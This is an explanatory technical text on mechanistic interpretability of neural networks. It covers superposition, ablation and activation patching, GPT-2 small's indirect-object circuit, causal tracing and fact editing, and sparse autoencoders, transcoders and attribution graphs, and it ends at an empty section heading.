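The dot product of any two of the vectors w₁, w₂ and w₃ is −½. The layer's activation is h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃, and the reading for feature i is ReLU(wᵢ · h).

| Features on | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Readings for features 1, 2, 3 |
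|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.5 | −0.87 | 0.5, 0, 0.5 |
| 2 and 3 | −1 | 0 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is on, the other two have dot products of −½ with it, and the ReLU turns these into zeros. When two are on, each subtracts half its value from the other's reading, so a weak feature can vanish. For example, if f₁ is 1 and f₂ is 0.4, the second reading is 0.4 − 0.5, which the ReLU sets to zero. When all three are on with equal values, they cancel, and no decoder can distinguish this from an input with no features on.

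Someone who recorded only neuron 1 would find that positive values indicate feature 1, while negative values could come from feature 2 or feature 3. Neuron 2 would be positive for feature 2 and negative for feature 3, and its recording would not reveal that the layer also stores feature 1. Rotating all three directions by 15 degrees makes both neurons respond to all three features but leaves every reading in the table unchanged.

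Whether this arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often features coincide. If each feature is on independently with probability p, the total squared error averages 1.5p² + 1.5p³. Storing two features perfectly and always guessing the average for the third gives an average error of p(1 − p). The two errors are equal when p is one third, and sharing has the lower error when p is smaller. When p is 5 percent, sharing gives an error of 0.004 and dropping a feature gives 0.048.

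### How many directions fit

In m dimensions, at most m directions can all be at right angles to each other, but far more fit if small overlaps are acceptable. If each vector's m entries are chosen at random to be +1/√m or −1/√m, the probability that two vectors have a dot product larger than ε in size is at most 2exp(−mε²/2). Adding this up over all pairs shows that some set of at least exp(mε²/4) vectors has no pair that overlaps by more than ε, so for a fixed ε, the number of vectors that fit grows exponentially with m.

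The formula guarantees about 28,000 directions for the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream at a tolerance of 0.1. Either doubling the dimensions or raising the tolerance to about 0.14 squares that number, to nearly 800 million.

Small overlaps add up, however. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by 1/64. If 100 other features are on at full strength, their contributions to one feature's reading typically total about 10/64, or 0.16. If 10,000 are on, the total is about 1.6, more than the feature's own signal of 1. The limit on storage therefore comes mostly from how many features are on at once. According to Shi and colleagues, a single weighted readout needs a width that grows nearly with the square of that number. Methods that search for the sparsest explanation of the activations need a width that grows only in proportion to the number itself. However,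 Bricken and colleagues worry that such methods could recover features that the network cannot access.

### What a trained toy model stores

None of this shows that training finds such arrangements. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested it with networks whose features they had chosen themselves. The network compresses a list of feature values x into a shorter list h = Wx and then tries to reconstruct x as

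x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is a feature's direction, so the entries of WᵀW are the dot products between directions. The three-feature example is this network with b = 0. Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training reduces the squared error, with more weight on more important features.

With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on S. When the features were usually on, the network represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and did not represent the rest. When the features were rarely on, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring corners have a positive overlap of about 0.31, which a ReLU alone does not remove, so the network learned a slightly negative b to suppress it. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions.

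Elhage and colleagues suspected that the neat geometry was partly peculiar to their model. They also recognised that its hidden units differ from the neurons of an MLP block. Rotating h and adjusting the weights to match leaves the output unchanged, so the axes have no special status. The residual stream is similar. MLP neurons are different because the activation function acts on each one separately. If the two neurons in the three-feature example had ReLUs, the ReLUs would turn feature 3's values of (−0.5, −0.87) into (0, 0), erasing the feature.

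They therefore trained other networks, with a ReLU on each hidden neuron, to compute the absolute value of every feature, a task that requires the ReLU. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), one feature takes two neurons, so 40 neurons can handle 20 features without sharing. When features were often active, each neuron served a single feature. When features were rare enough, the networks computed approximate absolute values for more features than they had neurons. At intermediate frequencies, many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for some others.

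### Computing is harder than storing

A network also has to compute new features from the ones it stores, and the exponential numbers for storage don't apply to this computation. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove that for a broad class of tasks, a network with n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features.

The proof compares the number of functions a network can compute with the number a task requires. A network whose weights take up B bits has at most 2 to the power B possible settings, so it can compute at most that many different functions. One of the tasks is to rearrange N features in any given order. There are N! orders, so the weights need at least log₂(N!) bits. For a million features that is about 18.5 million bits, or 1.16 million weights of 16 bits each, which would fill a square matrix for about 1,075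 neurons. Adler and Shavit extend the bound to networks that make some errors. They also construct a network that comes close to the bound without errors, provided few inputs are on at once. Networks can therefore compute in superposition, but the number of weights limits their capacity to do so.

Sharing neurons creates a further practical problem in networks with more than one layer. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (Linsefors and Bushnaq, 2025) shows how to embed many small networks in a large one that has too few neurons for each to have its own. Signals from the active small networks leak slightly into the inactive ones. In the next layer, the leaked signals pass through the inactive networks' weights and return to the active networks as noise. This noise starts in the second layer, so it doesn't occur in toy models with one layer of computation, such as the absolute-value networks.

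If the large network has D neurons per layer, each small network has d, and z small networks are in use at a time, roughly D²/(z²d²) small networks fit, leaving out constants and logarithms. With D = 10,000, d = 10 and z = 10, that is 10,000 small networks, ten times the 1,000 that would fit if each had its own neurons. With z = 50, only 400 fit, so separate neurons would be better.

### The car and the dogs

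Superposition can therefore benefit a network, within limits. The belief that real networks rely on it began with InceptionV1, in which Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in 2019 where a car feature seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. They concluded that the network was storing "car" as a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it, just as the readout above recovers feature 2 from two neurons that also serve other features. They used this example to introduce superposition in 2020.

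Cammarata now considers that a misreading. The combination could store something only if a later neuron had weights that pick it out, and he reports that "nothing reads that combination". He attributes the connections to ordinary generalisation and composition, and knows of no other published circuit with the right shape. If he is right about the weights, the founding example is not a case of superposition that the network uses. Such circuits may still exist, since the number published also depends on how many people have looked.

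The last layer of Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 became readable without any increase in size, so a shortage of neurons cannot by itself explain why the original's last layer was not. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for particular cars.

The basic toy model instead predicts that rare, unrelated features share directions when the network runs short of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues did find, however, that when two features tended to occur together, a network short of dimensions merged them into one direction and lost the difference between them. This could explain a neuron that responds to both wheels and windscreens. It is a less natural explanation for a general car neuron, because two kinds of car are usually alternatives rather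 than features that occur together.

Defenders of superposition can reply that neurons may look clean while still being shared between features. In the absolute-value networks, the strongest activations of many neurons came almost entirely from the primary feature, and secondary features appeared only at lower strengths. An audit that concentrates on strong activations would miss this sharing. Elhage and colleagues also predicted less superposition in mixture-of-experts models, where idle neurons take little computation and so there is less reason to share them. Tigges and colleagues studied a model of this type, so both sides would expect it to have clean neurons. Cammarata's own estimate is harder to dismiss on these grounds because it comes from a conventional model.

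Defenders also have evidence from InceptionV1 itself. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to its early layers, where single neurons detect curves at particular orientations. The autoencoders found detectors for orientations missing from that set, and they also split some polysemantic neurons into simpler features. This shows that the layers represent more than their individual neurons do. It is less clear whether this shows superposition, because a curve halfway between two detectors' orientations could partly activate both, and that pattern would look like an extra feature without needing extra storage.

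Bricken and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to split 512 neurons of a small language model into 4,096 features, most of which they could interpret. The 4,096 is not a count of what the network stores, because researchers choose how many features a sparse autoencoder has, and Shi and colleagues warn that it can divide one of the network's features into several.

### Superposition in one place but not another

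In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects well-trained transformers near full capacity to compress features in the residual stream but not in their MLP neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would create too much noise, that the residual stream needs compression much more, and that the drawbacks of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefits. She adds that a method for splitting a model's weights into components found fewer active components than neurons in the MLP blocks.

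Llama 3.1 8B has 112 MLP neurons for every dimension of its residual stream, so the neurons' output vectors cannot all be at right angles to one another, even if each neuron represents only one concept.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies connections that exist only because components pass information through a narrow stream. Two components that are never active together can still appear strongly connected in the weights. Labelling every neuron correctly would therefore not be enough to tell from the weights which neurons work together.

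The argument about MLP neurons is weaker. The noise calculations show that sharing does more harm than good when too many concepts are active at once, but not that trained language models have reached that point. The count of weight components is direct evidence, but its reliability depends on how completely the method finds them. In favor of sharing, inneratom-ai found that the largest Gemma 3 model, with 27 billion parameters, needs 21.5 percent of its neurons on each token, about 286,000, to keep its predictions nearly unchanged. If each neuron served one rare concept, a much smaller share should be enough. But neurons may also serve common concepts, so the figure does not establish that they are shared.

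Defenders sometimes argue that language models must share neurons because they know more facts than they have neurons. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, used a formula instead of training to construct MLP blocks that store facts at the best rate information theory allows. The number of weights needed for F facts grows as F log F. Each MLP neuron in Llama 3.1 8B has 12,288 weights, so a block can plausibly hold many more facts than it has neurons. Some neurons must then help with several facts, but those facts may have something in common, as they do for the "John" neuron that Shone and Dunlap found.

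### Measurements that could decide it

Both sides accept that some neurons are polysemantic, so counting them will not settle the dispute. A circuit like the one the car example seemed to show would be strong evidence for superposition. In such a circuit, a later neuron is active for cars but not for dogs, and gets its information about cars from neurons that each also respond to dogs. Changing those neurons in the proportions that represent cars should change the later neuron's activation and the network's answer, while equally large changes in other proportions should have much less effect. To show superposition in an entire layer, researchers would have to recover more features than the layer has neurons, using a decoder no more powerful than the network's next layer, and show that the network uses those features.

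Training a network at several sizes, and from different random starting weights, would test the claim that packing is arbitrary. If features share neurons only because the network has too few, unrelated features should share neurons more often as the network shrinks, and the pairings should often change between training runs. If neurons grow by extending what they already detect, the features that share a neuron should remain related at every size. The people judging whether features are related should not know which network a neuron came from. Repeated pairings alone would be weak evidence for the second explanation, because Elhage and colleagues found that superposition also tends to pair features that rarely occur together.

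Counting features also assumes that each feature is a direction, and that the length of the vector along that direction gives the feature's strength. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks when added to its activations at four different strengths. He also found pairs of vectors that each steered towards one task but, added together, steered towards an unrelated one. If a network's ordinary activations behave like this, one direction can stand for several concepts depending on the vector's length, and comparing the number of directions with the number of neurons would not show how many concepts a layer holds.

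## Experiments that switch off or swap internal activity

A count of the features in a layer would include information that the network never uses. Barez, Wu and colleagues recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that researchers using probes between 2016 and 2019 found a wide range of information in models. Those models may never have used some of it either.

Finding out which internal activity a network uses requires changing that activity and observing the effect. Neural networks suit such experiments unusually well because an experimenter can rerun the same input with one internal number changed and everything computed before it identical. Nobody can do this with a brain or an economy.

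### Choosing a replacement value

Zero ablation sets an activation to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over a set of inputs. The choice between them can change the result even in the first exclusive-or network, where h1 equals the number of inputs that are on and averages 1 over the four possible inputs.

| x1 | x2 | Output, intact | Output, h1 set to 0 | Output, h1 set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
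| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | −1 |

Setting h1 to zero (zero ablation) makes the network's output wrong whenever at least one input is on, while setting h1 to its average (mean ablation) makes it wrong only when the two inputs are equal. Mean ablation makes h1 look irrelevant on (0,1) and (1,0) because h1's activation on those inputs already equals its average.

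Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, prefer to switch off a component of a language model by replacing its output with its average rather than with zero. They argue that zero is arbitrary and that later parts of the network may rely on the average output as a constant. Zero ablation also gave them noisy results. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that substituting the average did more damage than substituting zero in image classifiers, so they used zero. A likely reason is that their units had ReLUs. If such a unit is off for most inputs, the next layer usually receives zero from it and may never receive the average.

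An average also depends on the inputs that go into it. Wang and colleagues studied sentences in which one name always appears twice, but they averaged over sentences with three different names. If they had averaged over the original sentences, the ablation would have preserved the information that a name was repeated, because it was the same in all of them.

Activation patching takes the replacement from another run. The experimenter picks two prompts that call for different answers, a "clean" one and a "corrupted" one, and saves the activations from both. Then the corrupted prompt goes through the network again, with one activation overwritten by its clean value. The usual score is

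(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

where each term is some measure of the output, such as the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. Suppose the clean prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and Mary's logit exceeds John's by 4. In the corrupted prompt Mary gives the drink, and the difference is −2. If copying one clean activation brings it up to 2.5, the score is 4.5/6, or 0.75. That one activation was enough to restore three quarters of the gap.

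A score of three quarters does not mean that the component accounts for three quarters of the effect. Scores for different components need not add up to a meaningful total, and a single score can be negative or greater than 1. For example, suppose the clean input to the first exclusive-or network is (0,1), which outputs 1, and the corrupted input is (1,1), which outputs 0. Patching h1 alone changes the output from 0 to −1, a score of −1, and patching h2 alone changes it to 2, a score of 2. The output returns to 1 only when both are patched.

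The result of patching also depends on the direction of copying. Suppose a network gives the right answer if either of two neurons is on, and that both are on for the clean prompt and off for the corrupted one. Copying one clean activation into the corrupted run fully restores the answer, but copying one corrupted activation into the clean run changes nothing, because each neuron is sufficient and neither is necessary. Patching also fails to detect components that behave the same way on both prompts. If both prompts call for a name, a component that detects this would score zero, even if the model's answer depended on it.

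### Do selective neurons matter more?

If a neuron responds to one recognisable thing, it is natural to suppose that the network depends on it for that thing. Morcos and colleagues tested the idea in three kinds of image classifier, the largest a 50-layer network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. For each unit they calculated

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation on its favourite class of image and μ_rest its average on all the others. A unit that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.5, and one that is active only on cats scores 1. Then they switched units off, one at a time, and measured how much worse the network became.

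The most selective units, which a researcher would most readily have labelled, were no more important than the rest. In a small network that read handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage caused by removing it was 0.095, and many highly selective units could be removed with hardly any effect. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures, the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less.

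Class selectivity is a narrow test of whether a unit is easy to label. A unit that detected wheels in cars, trucks and aeroplanes would be easy to describe but would have low class selectivity. Morcos and colleagues say they did not examine selectivity for such features. Ablating one unit at a time also cannot distinguish a useless unit from one that has a duplicate.

Their other experiments suggest that a network's dependence on single units varies with training. They trained some networks on randomly shuffled labels, which can only be memorised, and others on true labels. As they removed more units, the memorising networks deteriorated much faster. They found a similar difference among 200 networks with the same design and the same correctly labelled data. The five that did best on new images withstood the removals better than the five that did worst.

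### How many neurons a token needs

Removing many weak activations at once gives a different measure of importance. When Tigges and colleagues did this to their mixture-of-experts model, keeping only the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts, the loss rose by 2.9 percent. Loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

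That model also has a shared expert, which processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. inneratom-ai calculates that about 18 percent of the active neurons stayed on, including those in the shared expert. Ranking all the neurons together, instead of exempting the shared expert, means only 12 percent need to stay on for the same loss.

If the loss was initially 2, a 2.9 percent rise adds 0.058. If the loss rose by that amount on every token, the probability of each correct token would be multiplied by 0.94. The average loss would rise just as much if 99 tokens in 100 were unaffected and the probability of the remaining one fell to 1/330 of its original value.

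inneratom-ai kept the budget at 2.9 percent and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed to stay within it. The models had between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, and 17 of them were dense, meaning that every neuron is available for every token. In all four dense families the share of neurons needed fell as the models grew. In Google's Gemma 3 it went from 37.9 percent to 21.5 percent. But the largest Gemma 3 has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed rose about twentyfold.

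| Dense family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The last column exaggerates the contrast between the families, 20.5 against 1.4, because they cover different ranges of size. Doubling the number of parameters adds nearly 60 percent to the neurons needed in Gemma 3 and a little under 20 percent in Granite.

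Some of the rise may come from how it is measured. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so a 2.9 percent limit allows them a smaller absolute increase. A model with a loss of 3 may get worse by 0.087, but one with a loss of 2 by only 0.058. Choosing neurons by the strength of their activation may also overstate the number needed. A weakly active neuron with a long output vector can contribute more than a strongly active one with a short vector, so a better selection might need fewer neurons. The published figures are best read as upper limits.

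Reading a whole trace is still impractical. At one second per neuron, reading 286,000 neurons would take 79 hours, or about two working weeks, for a single token. The smallest Gemma 3 would take about four hours. Even with good labels, about 28,600 entries per token would be ambiguous if Cammarata's estimate that 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job applied to this model.

Few people need such a reading. The budget requires the model to predict everything about as well as before, including grammar, spelling, style and whatever later tokens will require, while a person with a question usually wants to know why the model chose one answer over another. The 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found for subject-verb agreement form a trace that explains such a choice, and reading them at the same pace would take a little over three minutes. Both numbers can be right because the shorter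 trace explains one preference and leaves the rest of the computation unexplained.

### The indirect-object circuit

A full explanation covers both which components matter and what each one passes to the next. The best-known attempt at this for a language model is Wang and colleagues' study of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019. They wrote 15 sentence templates modelled on the Mary and John example and filled them with random names, places and objects. The model's task is to name the person who receives something, the indirect object. Across 100,000 sentences, the right name's logit exceeded the wrong one's by 3.56 on average, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

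The researchers worked backwards from the output using path patching, a variant of activation patching. Ordinary patching changes a component's output and lets the change affect every later component. Path patching changes only what the component sends along chosen routes, so it can separate an attention head's direct effect on the logits from its effects through other heads. The replacement activations came from versions of the same sentences with three unrelated names.

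Only a few heads near the end of the model had a large direct effect on the answer. For three of them, replacing the head's output reduced the right name's lead. These three heads directed most of their attention to the indirect object (0.59 on average, out of 1), and Wang and colleagues suspected that the heads copied whatever name they attended to. To test this, the researchers fed many names through each head's weights as though the head were attending to that name. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. The researchers called the three heads "name movers".

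The next step was to find out why the name movers attend to Mary rather than John. An attention head compares a query vector at the current position with a key vector at every earlier one, and attends where they match. Patching the routes into the name movers' queries identified four heads that steer attention away from the repeated name. These four depend on other heads that detect the repetition. In effect, the whole circuit finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left.

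The circuit has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, or 18 percent. Wang and colleagues give its size as 1.1 percent of the model, counting each head separately at each text position. They also left all the MLP blocks running. The model still worked when any single MLP block except the first was removed, but not when all the later ones were removed together. Wang and colleagues left it to future work to determine what those blocks contribute.

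Wang and colleagues set three standards for the circuit. It should perform the task as well as the whole model (faithfulness), contain every component the model uses for the task (completeness), and contain no unnecessary components (minimality). The circuit did much better than a simpler one that was also faithful, but it failed the hardest tests. Two heads also push against the right answer by lowering the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model less confident, which would reduce its loss when it is wrong.

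The circuit is still used as a test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same task and the same small model, partly because there is so much earlier work to compare results with. But the circuit is now so well known that an AI agent that "discovers" it may only be remembering it, which makes the task a poor test of whether such agents can find anything new. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) prints an answer in which OpenAI's GPT-5 describes the circuit and lists heads from the published literature. The outline is right, but the answer credits the work to Anthropic, when most of the team was at Redwood Research. It also says the inhibiting heads suppress John's logit directly, when Wang and colleagues traced their influence through the name movers' attention.

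### Tracing a fact and editing it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used patching to investigate where a model stores a fact. *But is it really in Rome*, a LessWrong post, describes their method, called causal tracing. They took a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and corrupted the tokens that name the subject, so that the model could no longer identify the building. They then restored the clean activations one location at a time, for every combination of layer and token. If this brought back the answer "Paris", that location was a candidate for where the model retrieves the fact. They did this for 1,000 prompts that the model could complete correctly.

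Tracing found an especially strong effect from MLP blocks in the middle layers at the last token of the subject. Meng and colleagues then changed the weights of one such block to make the model give a new answer, for example that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. These edits often worked, and many people took this as confirmation that tracing had found where the fact was stored.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this inference in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They edited facts at different layers and compared how well each edit worked with the strength of the causal tracing effect at that layer. The two were almost unrelated. Some layers were better for editing than others, but the tracing results for a particular fact were almost no help in choosing which layer to edit.

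Causal tracing tests whether restoring a clean activation is enough to bring an answer back, while editing tests whether new weights can impose a different answer. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edit can add "Rome" at a layer that contributed nothing to the original answer, "Paris", provided that later layers still respond to it. A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can control the answer, but gives little evidence of where the original answer came from.

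In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue that it is an oversimplification to say that facts sit in a small number of "knowledge neurons", where one could read or rewrite them. In their view, this stronger claim does not adequately explain how models express facts.

In the companion study to their work on neuron outputs, Shone and Dunlap examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity material. Most of the "unlearning" methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it. A wrong answer after an intervention is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost the fact.

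### How an intervention can mislead

When Wang and colleagues switched off the name movers in GPT-2 small, other heads that do not normally supply the name began supplying it. Researchers call this self-repair, and it makes important components look dispensable. Suppose one component adds 3 to the right answer's lead, and a second makes up any shortfall if the first adds less. The lead stays at 3 when either is removed, so researchers would have to remove both to see that the model needs one of them.

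Training can produce backup components. Many networks are trained with dropout, which randomly switches off some units at each step. Morcos and colleagues point out that a network with enough capacity could become robust to this by copying information from one unit to several others. Researchers can look for backups by ablating components in groups, but there are too many groups to test easily. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs and nearly half a million triples, and testing pairs may not be enough because a backup may have its own backup.

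Interventions can also put the network into a state that no input would produce. In the first exclusive-or network, h1 can equal 2 only when the inputs add up to 2, and then h2 equals 1. Switching off h2 in that case leaves h1 = 2 and h2 = 0, so the network outputs 2, which it never does when intact. Using average activations can cause the same problem. For example, averaging over the inputs (0,0) and (1,1) gives h1 = 1 and h2 = 0.5, which also cannot occur together. Copying activations from a real run is safer because the network has produced each of them, but they may still be inconsistent with the activations that were not replaced.

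An extreme case is *Neuron Persona Library*, a website that records what happened when its makers pushed each of the 442,368 MLP neurons in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B up and then down, and asked the model "Who are you?" In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, about 4 percent, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. With one neuron in layer 7 pushed up, it said it was a smallpox virus. At full strength, the added vector was 1.25 times as long as the residual stream's typical vector at that layer, enough to turn the stream by 51 degrees if the two were at right angles. The makers tried weaker pushes only if the reply was incoherent. The replies show how adding a large multiple of a neuron's output vector can affect the model, which may have little to do with what the neuron does at ordinary strengths.

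Researchers often patch a direction in activation space when they think a concept is spread over several neurons. This can lead to a subtler error, which Makelov, Lange and Nanda described in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). The direction may combine a neuron that tracks the concept but doesn't affect the output with one that could affect the output but is normally inactive.

A simple example has three neurons, a, b and c, and an output of 2b + c. On the clean input a and c are both 1, on the corrupted input they are both −1, and b is 0 on both. Only c makes the output differ between the two inputs, because the output doesn't depend on a, and b never changes. Patching the clean values of a and b into the corrupted run leaves the output at −1, so the patch correctly scores zero.

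The result changes if we patch only the direction that runs equally along a and b. The clean pair (1, 0) and the corrupted pair (−1, 0) differ by 2 along a. The component of that difference along the diagonal is (1, 1), and adding it to the corrupted pair gives (0, 1). This turns on the previously inactive neuron b, and the output becomes 2 − 1 = 1. Patching this one direction therefore has a complete effect, even though patching all the activations had none. A researcher who tested only the diagonal would conclude that the network encodes the concept in that direction.

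Patching the whole set of neurons as a control would expose the mistake in this example. Wu, Geiger and colleagues objected in a 2024 reply that the definition is too broad because it counts as illusions some explanations that most people would want to accept. Their objection to the label is reasonable, but a patch that works only by activating an otherwise inactive neuron still misrepresents how the network reaches its answer on its own.

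### Facts that take many neurons to change

Self-repair and redundancy affect how to interpret a fact's trace. Shone and Dunlap found that many neurons usually have to be changed to make a model get a fact wrong. This would also happen if several separate routes led to the fact, each understandable by itself, so the finding doesn't rule out neuron-level explanation, although researchers had counted it as evidence against it.

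Shone and Dunlap found in their traces that the neurons involved in recalling a fact generally represented concepts related to that fact. They describe recall as running through several separate, interpretable paths.

Switching off one neuron at a time is a poor way to study a mechanism in which many neurons each contribute a little. Suppose the right answer leads by 3, and ten neurons each contribute 0.5 to the lead. Switching off any one of them leaves a lead of 2.5 and the same answer, so a researcher who tested them one at a time would conclude that none mattered. Reversing the result requires switching off seven, if the rest of the network doesn't react. Similarly, when a model is asked who wrote the fourth Gospel, the "John" neuron can contribute to the answer even if the model would have written "John" without it. No single neuron is responsible in such a case, but researchers can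 still identify and interpret most of the contributors.

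## Tracing a decision through learned features, neurons and weights

Ablation and patching identify the components an answer depends on. Someone who asks how a model reached its answer usually also wants the route from the prompt to the output, with each step labelled. Researchers draw these routes as graphs whose nodes are parts of the network and whose connections have measured strengths. They first have to choose what to use as nodes. Anthropic's best-known traces use features learned by a second network, while later studies use the model's own neurons or pieces of its weights.

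### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns to rewrite a list of activations x as a sum of a few features. Arora and colleagues write its first half as

f = g(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

where f has one entry per feature, W_enc is a matrix of weights, b_pre and b_enc are constants, and g is usually ReLU. The second half rebuilds the activations as x̂ = W_dec f + b_pre, so each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. In the standard version, training minimises

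‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalises feature activity, weighted by λ. An SAE usually has many more features than x has entries, in the hope that each feature in superposition will get its own entry.

The sparsity penalty can lead an SAE to learn a feature that the network did not store. In the earlier example of three features stored in two dimensions, features 1 and 2 together produce the activations (0.5, 0.87), a vector of length 1. Describing it as feature 1 plus feature 2 incurs a penalty of 2λ. An SAE with a fourth feature along (0.5, 0.87) can describe it with that feature alone, for a penalty of only λ. If features 1 and 2 occur together often enough, training favours adding the fourth feature.

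An SAE describes the activations at one place in a network but not how an MLP block produced them. A transcoder describes that step by imitating the block. Each of its features reads one direction and writes another, as a neuron does, so the direct connection between two features in different layers is the dot product of the direction the earlier one writes and the direction the later one reads. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) combined SAEs and transcoders to trace circuits in GPT-2 small, including the one that identifies indirect objects.

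Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder. Its features read the residual stream at one layer and help to predict the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = W(1→ℓ) a(1) + W(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + W(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a(ℓ) holds that layer's feature activations, and ŷ(ℓ) is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The sparsity penalty uses tanh, which levels off, so it penalizes a very strong activation only slightly more than a fairly strong one.

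The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, had 30 million features, with about 235 active per token. Ameisen and colleagues also trained 10 million features for an 18-layer research model, then ran that model with its MLP outputs replaced by the predicted ones. Its top prediction for the next token matched the original model's on half of the test prompts. The test excluded easy cases, where the original gave one token a probability above 80 percent, but a substitute that differs this often still cannot explain the original without some correction.

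### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph explains one output token on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues run the original model on the prompt and record its activations. They then replace each MLP block with the transcoder's features and, at every layer and token, add an error term equal to the real MLP output minus the transcoder's prediction. They also freeze the recorded attention patterns, which determine how much each position takes from every other, and the recorded denominators that rescale the residual stream.

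The corrected model reproduces the original's output exactly. This is true by construction, and a useless transcoder would pass the same check with everything in its error terms. The benefit of the procedure is that only additions and multiplications by fixed numbers now lie between one feature's output and another's input. The influence of a source feature s on a target feature t is therefore

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

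where a(s) is the source's activation and w(s→t) sums every direct path between them, through the residual stream or the frozen attention. If a feature has an activation of 4 and the weight is 0.5, it contributes 2. All the contributions to a feature add up to its input before the threshold. Tokens of the prompt and error terms also contribute, but nothing feeds into an error term, so a trace that reaches one stops there.

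Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the next step is pruning. The algorithm ignores the signs of the influences and scales them so that those arriving at each node add up to 1. A path's influence is the product of the scaled influences along it, and a node's total influence is the sum over all its paths. If A is the matrix of scaled influences, the formula A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I gives these totals. Suppose an output gets 0.6 of its input from node P and 0.4 from node Q, and P gets half of its input from Q. Q's total influence is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.7. Because the calculation ignores signs, a node that opposes the answer can score as highly as one that supports it.

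Pruning makes a graph smaller but less detailed. On one prompt, a graph of 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, meaning that features and tokens, rather than error terms, supplied most of the input to the important nodes. Graphs of 55 and 27 nodes scored 0.70 and 0.58.

People then name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it, the tokens it promotes and its neighbours in the graph, and they group similar features into "supernodes". When the research model had to complete the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", three features responded to different forms of the word "digital". Only the word's first letter mattered for this task, so the researchers put the three features in one group. Ameisen and colleagues found no automatic method that could do this well enough. They also chose not to measure how much of the behaviour their final diagrams account for,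 because the diagrams deliberately leave out necessary but dull parts, such as features that register that a prompt is about mathematics.

The last step is to test the diagram in the original model. The experimenters push a group's activations to negative values and check whether later groups and the output change as the graph predicts. Some of this agreement is guaranteed, because the procedure holds the MLP outputs fixed over a chosen range of layers, so effects on features within that range must match the graph. Changes in the model's answer are better evidence.

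### From Dallas to Austin

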